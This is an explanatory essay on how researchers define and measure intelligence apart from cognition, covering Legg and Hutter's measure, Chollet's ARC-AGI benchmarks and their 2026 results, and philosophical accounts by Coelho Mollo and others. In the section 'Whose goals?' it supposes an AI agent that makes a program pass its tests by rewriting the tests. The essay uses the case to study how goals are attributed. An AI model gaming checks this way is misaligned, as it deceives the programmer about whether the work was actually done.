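| π | The agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history |
| E | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
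| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | The instruction to add up the results |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58, which counts as wrong only because the formula is more complicated than adding 2 each time.

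*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, because a simple hypothesis can fit all the data and still be false. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this with an example in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes earns the note in the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. They consider yes the intelligent answer in that round even though it is fatal. Their measure supports this because it gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe, and a trap in round thirteen makes the program longer.

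The equation gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a very low score because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, ranks higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described in 2005 and that nobody could build. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, given what has happened so far, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank, since human brains are specialised for human senses, and suggested that some learning programs might not be far behind.

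### Two agents and a change of machine

A box with two buttons can show how the sum works. Each trial has ten rounds, and in every round a light comes on at random over one of the buttons. Each correct press gives a reward of 0.1. In the first environment, only the left button is correct. In the second, a press is correct if it differs from the one before, and the first press is always correct. In the third, the lit button is correct.

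One agent, the Stayer, presses the left button first, then repeats any press that earns a reward and switches buttons after any press that doesn't. The other, the Follower, always presses the lit button.

The Stayer earns the full 1.0 in the first environment. In the second, it alternates between winning and losing because it repeats its choice after a win and changes it after a loss, so it earns 0.5. In the third, it is right half the time on average, so its expected reward is 0.5. The Follower's expected reward is 0.5 in the first environment and 1.0 in the third. In the second, it is certain to get the first reward and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other nine, so its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55.

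Suppose the shortest programs for the three environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits on machine A. Real programs would be much longer, but only the differences between their lengths affect the ranking. Machine B has a built-in instruction for lights, so the shortest programs on machine B take 3, 2 and 1 bits, in the same order.

| Environment | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B | Stayer's reward | Follower's reward |
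|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Changing buttons pays | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Lit button pays | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On machine A the Stayer scores 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 0.69, and the Follower scores 0.25 + 0.1375 + 0.125, or about 0.51. On machine B the Stayer scores 0.50 and the Follower 0.70. Changing the machine reverses which agent counts as more intelligent, though neither has changed its behaviour.

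Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other by first running a suitable program, so switching machines can lengthen the shortest descriptions by no more than the length of that program. But each additional bit halves a weight, and in this example two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would rank higher on every reference machine. The choice of machine matters when each agent does better in some environments, and those are the hard cases in comparing species too. Legg and Hutter called their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and no human ability appears in the equation, but someone still has to choose the machine. They admitted that this choice could change the ranking, expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines, and had found no elegant way to remove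 it.

### A score nobody can calculate

Even with the machine fixed, nobody can calculate Υ. To know that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but nobody can tell how far off it still is.

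Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments they describe, and averaging the results with suitable weights. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the measure into a working test, a task they called "not straightforward".

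A more basic complaint is that the equation leaves out how the agent works. Block's machine, which looks up all its replies in an enormous table, could get a high score if its table covered enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this. They "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, because what matters to them is that it can solve so many problems. They leave computing resources out of the definition for a similar reason. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

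In this sense they define intelligence without cognition. But an agent with a high score must have some cognition in the broad sense. Suppose a second box is identical to the first except that only the right button pays. An agent that does well with both boxes must let earlier rewards affect its later presses, so it has to take in information, keep it and act on it. It does not follow that the agent has cognition in the narrow sense, because the Stayer manages both boxes by remembering one press and whether it paid.

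### Tests for any species or machine

The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had started from intelligence tests and produced one that people could take. His C-Test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter series like those in an ordinary intelligence test, but the difficulty of each question is calculated. *Universal Intelligence* reproduces several of them. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two series, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other running forwards and skipping every second letter, so the next letter is g.

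Hernández-Orallo made the complexity computable by using a version that also counts how long a program takes to run, which removes the problem of programs that never stop. He chose only questions whose intended answer was much simpler than any alternative, so the choice of reference machine mattered less. People found the more complex questions harder, as expected if the calculation measures difficulty.

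A dog can't take the C-Test, and a program can do well on it without being able to do anything else. The test is also passive, because the questions stay the same whatever the subject does.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test for people, animals and machines that would adjust its difficulty and speed to each test-taker. In a discouraging early trial, a simple learning program did about as well as the people, although nobody thought it was as intelligent. The environments were abstract patterns of symbols and rewards, and people had little chance to use most of what they know.

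Using rewards instead of instructions creates another difficulty, which Legg and Hutter take from research on animals. The subject has to discover the task while trying to solve it, so a low score may mean that it never understood the task. The tester also has to choose the rewards and the form in which the subject receives information. Fink had that trouble with his turtles, and a program can't be motivated by hunger. A common measure of complexity makes the questions comparable across species, but it doesn't account for differences in what each species sees and wants.

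Like Υ, the C-Test does not take into account how a system reaches its answers. Complexity is a property of the pattern in the question, and the correct next letter earns the mark however the system finds it.

### Paying for skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to measuring intelligence by skill. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a game, yet the system may play the next game very badly. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience (what it encounters while learning).

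Roughly, Chollet's formula divides the skill a system reaches on a task by the sum of its priors and its experience. Skill counts for more on tasks that demand more generalisation, where what the system has seen doesn't already contain the solution. The formula then averages over a chosen range of tasks. It measures knowledge by program length, as Legg and Hutter measured complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

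Suppose two programs make the same moves in a hundred unfamiliar games. One had trained on millions of similar games. The other started out knowing only that games have pieces and rules, and learned the rest in ten rounds. If the programs would also behave alike in every other environment, Legg and Hutter's equation gives them the same score, because it ignores how an agent was trained before the test. Chollet's gives the second a far higher score because it reached the same skill with much less experience.

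The two sides are closer than this suggests. An agent that learns slowly during one of Legg and Hutter's environments loses reward there, so their measure favours efficient learning once the test has begun. They also considered the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answered that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. Chollet would agree, but their equation doesn't reflect this distinction, because an agent that starts with all the answers gets full marks.

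Chollet's definition also makes it hard to decide when to start counting a learner's experience. A child learns to sort objects after a few examples, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the child's brain. If that preparation is ignored, people look like very efficient learners. Chollet treats it as a set of priors and tries to give every test-taker the same ones. His test is therefore explicitly a test of human-like intelligence. Other systems can take it, but it is fair only to those that start with something like a person's basic assumptions about objects and numbers.

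*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. His formula, however, compares only what goes into that process with what comes out. It would still exclude Block's table, because the programmers' work of writing every reply would count as an enormous prior. Chollet can therefore tell the table from a fast learner by looking at how it came to have its behaviour, which Legg and Hutter can't do from the behaviour alone. Learning a skill from a few examples also requires taking in and using information, so a system that is intelligent by Chollet's definition must be cognitive in the broad sense, though the definition doesn't specify which kind of cognition it uses.

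### The puzzles fall

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule, such as filling every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver then has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules rely on the sort of knowledge small children have and require no language. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, separately from the knowledge a system has stored.

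The test is now in its third version, ARC-AGI-3. According to Chollet (2026), it puts an agent into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results released on 4 December by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

| Version | Earlier best AI score | Position in late 2026 |
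|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Low for several years | Nearly saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% in the 2025 competition | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Below 1% in March 2026 | 81.2% with the standard set-up, 100% with a provider's own |

The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 belong to different models, and much of the gap comes from memory. Under the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard set-up and 100% under the provider's. The 81.2% figure belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in an earlier model.

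Anyone applying the definition therefore has to decide what counts as the system. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that general settings available to every user are fair, but software built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, is not. This follows from the definition, because any knowledge of the puzzles that developers put into the software is a prior that the model didn't have to acquire.

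*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. With this software and no change to the models themselves, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games, at a time when the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78%.

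### What a perfect score measures

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions because it takes experience into account. A system gets full marks only by finishing every level in no more actions than a typical person needs on a first attempt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the organisers had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI. In September, GPT-6 Astra, using its provider's set-up, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

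By that count the model learns more efficiently than people do, but the count begins when the game begins, and Chollet's formula also divides by everything the system brought with it. Earlier training helps a great deal, even though the puzzles are meant to be new enough that it doesn't. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 using a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The system had several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and for one submission Frieder also used a version of the model trained further by trial and error. On the same leaderboard, as Faisal notes, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

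The small model might be the more intelligent of the two by Chollet's definition, because it started with much less prior knowledge. Nobody can tell from the leaderboard, which reports skill but not priors. High scores have therefore shown that ARC tests only part of the definition, but they have not refuted it. Chollet introduced the definition to measure skill relative to priors, and the scores leave the priors out.

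*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests another reason for doubt, that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) examines a related weakness in the first version. Producing one correct grid doesn't show that a system has acquired the rule as a skill, so the paper tests whether the system can use the same rule in closely related tasks. Morgan did something similar when he threw Tony's ball against the other side of the corner.

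ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It took this position when it launched ARC-AGI-3, not in response to later scores. The test's games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. Unlike Boring, the organisers never defined intelligence as what their tests test, so they can replace an outdated test without changing the definition. The next version, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas. That may be a better test of intelligence, but inventing something is not obviously the same ability as learning a skill quickly, so the definition may have to change.

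The scoring still does not measure process, but the organisers discuss it at length in their account of the results. ARC Prize divides what the games require into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, most of which would count as cognition even in the narrow sense. It also examined the notes GPT-6 Astra wrote during play. The model had invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which control moved which part, and what to do next. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to two mechanisms. Such a note meets the usual definition of a representation, although it is written text that anyone can read.

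## Proposals to separate intelligence from cognition, 2006 to 2026

Legg, Hutter and Chollet defined intelligence without having to define cognition. Other researchers have tried to define the two words together, so that each names something the other does not. In 2006 the philosophers Susan Hurley and Matthew Nudds published *Rational Animals?*, a collection of essays, and Coelho Mollo lists their chapter in it among the few works that don't confuse intelligence with cognition or rationality. Coelho Mollo's 2022 proposal is the most detailed. It builds on an observation the philosopher Ellen Fridland made in 2015 about the word "cognitive".

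### What philosophers and scientists mean by "cognitive"

In a chapter of Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's collection *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), Fridland notes that cognitive scientists usually use "cognitive" to mean something like "mental". In that sense, perception, memory and learning automatically count as cognitive. Philosophers usually use the word to mean something like "intelligent", so they can sensibly ask whether seeing is cognitive.

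These usages correspond roughly to the broad and narrow senses of cognition. Hurley compared the narrow view to a sandwich, with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling. Replacing "cognitive" with "intelligent" does little harm on the narrow view, but it causes problems when a biologist shows that a bacterium is cognitive in the broad sense and then calls it intelligent.

Coelho Mollo uses the broad sense, partly because the narrow sense would exclude much of what cognitive scientists study. Besides reasoning, they study perceptual biases, fixed habits and inborn ways of learning.

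### Learning and luck

Fridland asks what makes a behaviour or mental process intelligent, and her answer is learning. She defines learning as a change, resulting from experience or reasoning, that helps a creature reach its goals. A common definition in psychology requires only a fairly lasting change in behaviour due to experience, so it would count post-traumatic stress disorder as learning. Fridland's definition excludes the disorder because the change doesn't serve the person's goals.

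Her definition combines flexibility with success, and she argues that neither is enough alone. A driver who stops in the middle of the road to dance the mambo is flexible but not intelligent. Someone who keeps making true but irrelevant remarks in a conversation has full control over what they say, but that control doesn't make them intelligent.

Because an action can succeed by luck, Fridland requires that the creature would have acted differently if the action had been the wrong one. The first time Morgan's terrier lifted the latch, he would have pushed his head there whether or not doing so opened the gate. Practice made the habit reliable, but his short cut to the ball failed Fridland's condition when Morgan threw the ball against the other side of the corner.

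Fridland accepts the odd result that an all-knowing God would not be intelligent, because God would have nothing left to learn. A program that learns during training and never changes afterwards raises a more practical version of the same problem. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, seems to have met her definition of learning while it was being trained, although it could only play Go.

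### Five requirements and four features

Coelho Mollo began by setting five requirements that a concept of intelligence would have to meet to be useful to psychologists, biologists and AI researchers.

The concept of intelligence should not favour any species in advance, so language and chess can't be the standard. It should not favour any origin, so a system can qualify whether it evolved or was engineered. It should not favour any internal mechanism, because different brains, programs or colonies may produce intelligence in different ways, though he would drop this requirement if scientists found that only one kind of organisation could produce it. It should help to explain something that "cognition" and "rationality" don't already cover. It should also stay close enough to scientists' present usage to refine it, without simply accepting whatever they say.

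He defined intelligence by behaviour to meet the three kinds of neutrality, and he chose features that most existing definitions share to meet the requirement about usage. On his account, a system is intelligent if its behaviour is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough. General behaviour is appropriate in a variety of circumstances. Flexible behaviour changes appropriately when circumstances are new, altered or uncertain. Goal-directed behaviour suits goals the system plausibly has. Adaptive behaviour changes appropriately in light of what has happened to the system before.

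Fridland thinks that learning explains the other features. Coelho Mollo suspects that none of the four is more central than the rest, but takes no firm position. He also excludes systems that handle only one kind of task, such as recognising objects, however well they learned it.

All of this comes in degrees, but Coelho Mollo prefers a vague threshold below which the word "intelligent" doesn't apply. Without one, nearly everything alive could count as slightly intelligent, and he objects that calling a bacterium slightly intelligent adds little to calling it cognitive. He leaves it to experiment whether bacteria and plants are above the threshold.

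Levin could reply that his experiments measure something more specific than cognition, namely how well cells reach a result when someone blocks the usual route. Coelho Mollo answers this kind of reply by arguing that anyone who finds intelligence everywhere, but then separates the simple cases from the demanding ones, is using his threshold and calling it something else.

### One without the other

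Coelho Mollo treats cognition as a kind of process. He doesn't settle whether that process is computation with internal representations or the self-maintenance of living things, but he leans towards representations, because defining cognition as self-maintenance would make cognitive science include most of biology.

Two kinds of bee show how a system could be cognitive without being intelligent. The biologist Anna Dornhaus describes them in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, a chapter on what evolution on Earth suggests about life elsewhere. Some solitary bees in the southwestern United States feed from a single species of cactus and inherit the ability to recognise and handle its flowers. A young bumble bee has to learn what a flower is and how to get food out of each kind. Learning takes time and leads to mistakes, but bumble bees can learn to feed from any type of flower,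 and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists build.

A cactus bee takes in information and acts on it, so its feeding is cognitive in the broad sense. Judged by its feeding alone, the bee is not intelligent by Coelho Mollo's definition, because the behaviour suits one plant and hardly changes with experience. Judging the whole bee fairly would also mean considering its other behaviour, such as finding its nest. Dornhaus points out that the cactus bee has the better strategy in an environment that stays the same for many generations, because it wastes no time on learning. An animal can therefore do well without much intelligence.

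Whether intelligence can exist without cognition depends on which account of cognition is right. If cognition is self-maintenance, a computer program could behave in a general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive way without having any cognition. If cognition is computation with representations, Coelho Mollo thinks this is less likely, because those four features seem to require a system to store and reuse information about the world.

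Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition requires representations whose meaning does not depend on how other people use them, and Coelho Mollo finds it plausible that AlphaGo's representations fail this condition. A program might then compute with representations and behave intelligently without being cognitive. People who agree about everything the program does could still disagree about whether it is cognitive.

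Rationality differs from both intelligence and cognition because it requires meeting a norm. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished several meanings of the word in *Rational Animals?*. Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that someone reached a belief by reasoning. Economists and evolutionary biologists usually mean that a choice comes close to the best possible result, such as the most money or offspring, however the chooser arrived at it. In the economists' sense, Deep Blue and AlphaGo are each rational within a single game, and Coelho Mollo calls them rational but not intelligent.

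Keeping the words apart also changes what counts as an explanation of intelligence. Saying that a crow is intelligent because it uses representations explains very little, since plenty of unintelligent perception uses them too. Coelho Mollo suggests that very general and flexible behaviour needs representations that a system can store, reuse and combine in new ways, roughly as people combine words. More map-like representations may be enough for an animal that is flexible only when finding its way or dealing with companions. Even then, representations explain only part of the behaviour, because bodies, landmarks and written notes also contribute to it.

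### Two views of the same system

Brock separates the words differently. Studying cognition means asking about mechanism: which algorithms a system runs, which representations it needs, and where its methods fail. Studying intelligence means asking how those computations produce behaviour that solves problems and achieves goals.

He illustrates this with an ordinary computer. Its cognition would include how it codes numbers, the circuit that multiplies them, the operating system and the applications. Its intelligence would be what happens between the computer and its user when they solve a problem together.

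Brock's distinction resembles Newell and Simon's view of intelligence from outside and cognition from inside, and it uses the two words for two questions about one system. Coelho Mollo uses them for two overlapping sets of systems, so a cactus bee can be in one set and not the other. It is hard to see how the bee could have cognition in Brock's sense without intelligence, since he describes cognition as the mechanism that produces intelligence.

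Brock doesn't keep to the distinction in his own paper. A few pages earlier, he describes intelligence as a subset of computations, with special properties that researchers haven't yet identified. He argues that a mechanism should be easier to characterise than behaviour, because one mechanism can produce endlessly varied behaviour in different surroundings. One property he proposes is that parts of the system can interact in ways nobody planned. When researchers grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail, the nerve grew a connection and the tadpole began to respond to what the eye detected.

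If intelligence is a kind of computation, it belongs with mechanism, where Brock also places cognition. He could say instead that the special computations *cause* intelligence, but he would still need a description of intelligent behaviour to know which computations to look for. He remarks that cognitive science and intelligence research have been productive without settling the difference between intelligence and cognition.

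### New goals

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) make cognition part of the definition. They propose that human intelligence is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of artificial intelligence is the same, except that it refers to an artificial system instead of a person and to computational algorithms instead of perceptual and cognitive processes.

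Gignac and Szodorai's "maximal" refers to what people can do, which may be more than they usually do. Scores on intelligence tests correlate only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. Coelho Mollo's "often enough" refers to what a system actually does, so a brilliant person who rarely bothers to think would count as more intelligent under Gignac and Szodorai's definition than under his.

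The word "novel" excludes skill that comes from practice. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82, and one later reached 106. But such gains hardly spread to other abilities. In another study, people who trained on digits didn't even improve with letters. Gignac and Szodorai call this kind of practised skill expertise. In 2024 they judged that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, with much less evidence of intelligence, because developers often trained them on the content of the tests. The ARC-AGI-3 games, released in 2026, are a better test by this standard because a system has to discover both the rules and the goal.

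They also reject adaptation as a definition of intelligence, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning. A tan is even adaptive in Coelho Mollo's sense, because it is an appropriate change that results from earlier contact with the world. But it isn't general or flexible, which is a good reason for him to require all four features together.

Gignac and Szodorai criticise Legg and Hutter for not specifying a mechanism, and so failing to distinguish cognition from computation. Gignac and Szodorai's own measurements don't make that distinction either. For practical purposes, they define both kinds of intelligence by success on a new, standardised task with answers that experts agree on, and the score would be the same whichever kind of process produced it. "Cognitive" and "computational" are therefore only labels for the kind of test-taker, which Coelho Mollo's neutrality requirements were meant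 to keep out of the definition.

### Smart without being "intelligent"

Dornhaus uses "intelligence" in two senses and distinguishes them with quotation marks. The ordinary, widespread kind is problem solving, which includes learning, navigation, recognising companions and adjusting behaviour to new information. By this account, even bacteria have some of it, because they learn, follow chemical gradients and signal to each other. The human-like kind is an exceptional degree of abstract thought and flexibility, together with life in large cooperative societies, which made language and accumulated culture possible.

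Dornhaus expects the first kind wherever there is life, because it is a net benefit in so many environments. The second kind has appeared once. If each of roughly ten million species had a chance to evolve it, the odds look like one in ten million, though Dornhaus admits that nobody can estimate the odds even roughly.

This distinction is useful, but it separates people from everything else on Earth rather than intelligence from cognition. The widespread kind of intelligence is close to cognition in the broad sense, and Dornhaus says that the chapter largely equates intelligence with cognitive problem solving.

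### Four systems and three definitions

The table applies three of the definitions to *E. coli*, a New Caledonian crow, AlphaGo and an AI agent of late 2026 (a language model that can take actions as well as answer). The evidence about the crow comes from the experiments with stones and water, and the evidence about the agent comes from ARC-AGI-3. Gignac and Szodorai define only human and artificial intelligence, so the table extends their definition to cover the bacterium and the crow.

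| | Coelho Mollo: general, flexible, goal-directed, adaptive behaviour | Gignac and Szodorai: maximal capacity to achieve novel goals | Dornhaus: problem solving, or human-like intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Probably not. It adjusts to changing concentrations of food, but in a narrow range of tasks. | No. Reaching food is not a new goal for it. | It solves problems, since it learns and follows gradients. It is not human-like. |
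| Crow | Probably. It makes tools, and it changes its choices as it learns which ones raise the water. | Probably. The water tubes were new to it, although it had practised dropping stones. | It solves problems. It is not human-like, because it lacks language and a culture on the human scale. |
| AlphaGo | No. It plays only Go. | No. It has expertise, from long practice at one game. | It solves problems of one kind. It is not human-like. |
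| AI agent | Yes. It handles many kinds of task, and in unfamiliar games it changes its plans as it finds out what works. | Yes. It completes new games that have fixed scoring. | It solves problems. It is human-like in language and abstract thought, but does not live in a cooperative society. |

The definitions classify the crow and the agent the same way but differ on the bacterium and AlphaGo, which do one thing or a few things well. Dornhaus's wider sense includes both. Coelho Mollo excludes both because they do too little, and Gignac and Szodorai exclude them because what they do isn't new.

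A column for cognition would look quite different. If cognition is self-maintenance, the bacterium is cognitive, despite ranking lowest on intelligence, and the agent is not. The agent would then be an example of what Coelho Mollo thought possible, a system that is intelligent without being cognitive. If cognition is computation with representations, the agent is plausibly cognitive, unless the meaning of those representations has to be independent of the people who wrote its training text.

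### A label for a jumble of traits

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam describe intelligence as a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped human ancestors survive, such as planning, communication, tool use and counting. They think there is no single thing to define. In people these traits develop together, so someone who speaks a complex language can almost certainly also plan dinner. Nothing guarantees that the traits go together in sea otters, so we can't assume that an otter that uses a tool also counts and plans.

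Desmond and Haslam suggest that surprise prompts us to call behaviour intelligent. California ground squirrels chew up shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent from the snakes. People find this clever, but think the same squirrel is stupid when it freezes in front of a car. Freezing helps against the squirrel's natural predators, which notice movement, so both behaviours usually keep it alive. Desmond and Haslam conclude that the difference is in the observer. They give the same explanation for why people stopped counting chess as a mark of intelligence once computers won at it. The programs no longer surprised people, even though they played no worse than before.

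This account of when people say "intelligent" is believable, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that scientists can't give the word a better use. Under Coelho Mollo's definition, an experimenter can overrule the observer's surprise. The squirrel's freezing is inflexible because the squirrel does the same thing when the danger is a car, and the experimenter would have to find out whether the rubbing changes with circumstances before calling it more intelligent.

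Desmond and Haslam also compare intelligence to a rainbow, which exists only for someone standing at the right angle to the sun. But physicists can calculate where each observer will see it. People can study something exactly even if it depends on a point of view, as long as they state the point of view.

Coelho Mollo considered dropping the word "intelligence" and admits the idea is attractive, since researchers have studied intelligence for a century and still struggle to say what it is. But he argues that their definitions agree more than people notice, and that general, flexible behaviour needs explanations that cognition as a whole doesn't. He doesn't claim that intelligence is a natural category, so he could accept that it is a human grouping, as long as the grouping helps scientists.

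It would be a greater problem if the four features seldom occurred together. Dornhaus reports that whether a species has one cognitive skill is a poor guide to whether it has others. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own even when the difference is extremely subtle, yet they feed the cuckoo chick, which looks nothing like their young. This finding counts strongly against treating "intelligent" as a summary of an animal's skills. It counts less against Coelho Mollo's account, which requires behaviour to be flexible across a fair range of tasks but not all of them.

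Coelho Mollo's definition also counts against ranking everything in one order, because it gives a threshold and several things that vary above it, but no way to combine them into a single measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes how people discussing AI often assume that all intelligent beings fall on a single scale, with humans as an important benchmark. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" need such a scale, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless amounts of it can be compared.

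### Whose goals?

Coelho Mollo describes behaviour as "appropriate" in each of his four features, and whether behaviour is appropriate depends on the system's goals. He requires only that the system "plausibly possesses" those goals, which leaves whoever is judging a lot of room to decide what they are.

Gignac and Szodorai note that programmers set an AI system's goals. A chess program has the goal of winning without wanting to win. If having goals required choosing them, the program would have none, and neither would a bacterium, whose need for food comes from natural selection. Coelho Mollo can say that a goal's origin doesn't matter, in keeping with his requirement about origins. Dornhaus likewise treats intelligence as serving goals without determining them.

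That still leaves the problem of finding out what the goal is. In *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), the AI researcher Rich Sutton began from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and asked whether a thermostat has a goal. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton answered that a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. By this standard AlphaGo has a goal, because anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict a good deal about its play without knowing how it works.

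But two observers can find different goals useful. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent does so by rewriting the tests. This was appropriate if its goal was to get a pass, but not if its goal was to do what the programmer wanted. To look for evidence of which goal it had, an experimenter could lock the tests and see whether the agent repairs the program or looks for another way to get a pass. No one can apply Coelho Mollo's definition without some such experiment, and the result may be that the agent pursues different goals at different times.

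### How often is "often enough"?

Coelho Mollo acknowledges that nobody can fix in advance how often is "often enough", or which circumstances count as different. The second difficulty is more serious, because an animal's success rate depends on how its circumstances are counted. Suppose an animal faces twenty tests, of which twelve are mazes of different shapes and eight involve tools, hidden food or companions. It solves all the mazes and nothing else. If each maze counts as a separate circumstance, its success rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the mazes count as one kind of task, the rate is 1 out of 9, or 11%.

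AlphaGo raises the same question, since it has played well in an enormous number of positions that were new to it. Coelho Mollo counts them all as one task, Go. That is surely sensible, but it is a judgement about how to divide up tasks, which AlphaGo's behaviour cannot settle. Legg and Hutter faced a similar choice when they picked a reference machine, which determines the weight given to each environment. Fridland, too, says that nobody can specify exactly how widely a creature must be able to apply what it knows.

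Coelho Mollo would set the threshold wherever it is most useful for explaining and predicting behaviour, but the most useful threshold may vary between fields. A biologist might want one that separates bumble bees from cactus bees, while an engineer might want one that separates an agent from AlphaGo. If each field set its own threshold, they would all be using Coelho Mollo's four features, but "intelligent" would mean something different in a paper on insects than in a paper on software. He wants a concept that the different sciences can share, but allows that there may not be one.

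## Judging behaviour across species and machines, 2017 to 2026

Even if biologists and engineers all adopted Coelho Mollo's definition of intelligence and agreed on his threshold, they could still disagree about a particular crow or program, because they have seen only its results on some tests. A pupil who gets a sum right may have worked it out or remembered the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call on the same problem in animals, where very different mechanisms can produce exactly the same behaviour.

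Failures are ambiguous too. A pupil who gets a sum wrong may be unable to add, or may have misread a 7 as a 1. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on the test. They know a good deal about why performance falls short of competence in people, but much less about why it does in an octopus or a language model.

Even someone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour needs to know how a system produces that behaviour. General and flexible behaviour has to hold up across many circumstances, and any test samples only a few of them. Whether a success will carry over to the rest depends on how the system achieved it.

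### Treating a computer as another species

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz proposed that people who test AI should borrow the methods of comparative cognition, a field that has faced the problem of judging abilities from behaviour for over a century. Before crediting a machine with an ability, researchers should list the other ways it could have passed the test and run experiments to rule them out. If the machine fails, they should change how they present the task and see whether it still fails before concluding that it lacks the ability.

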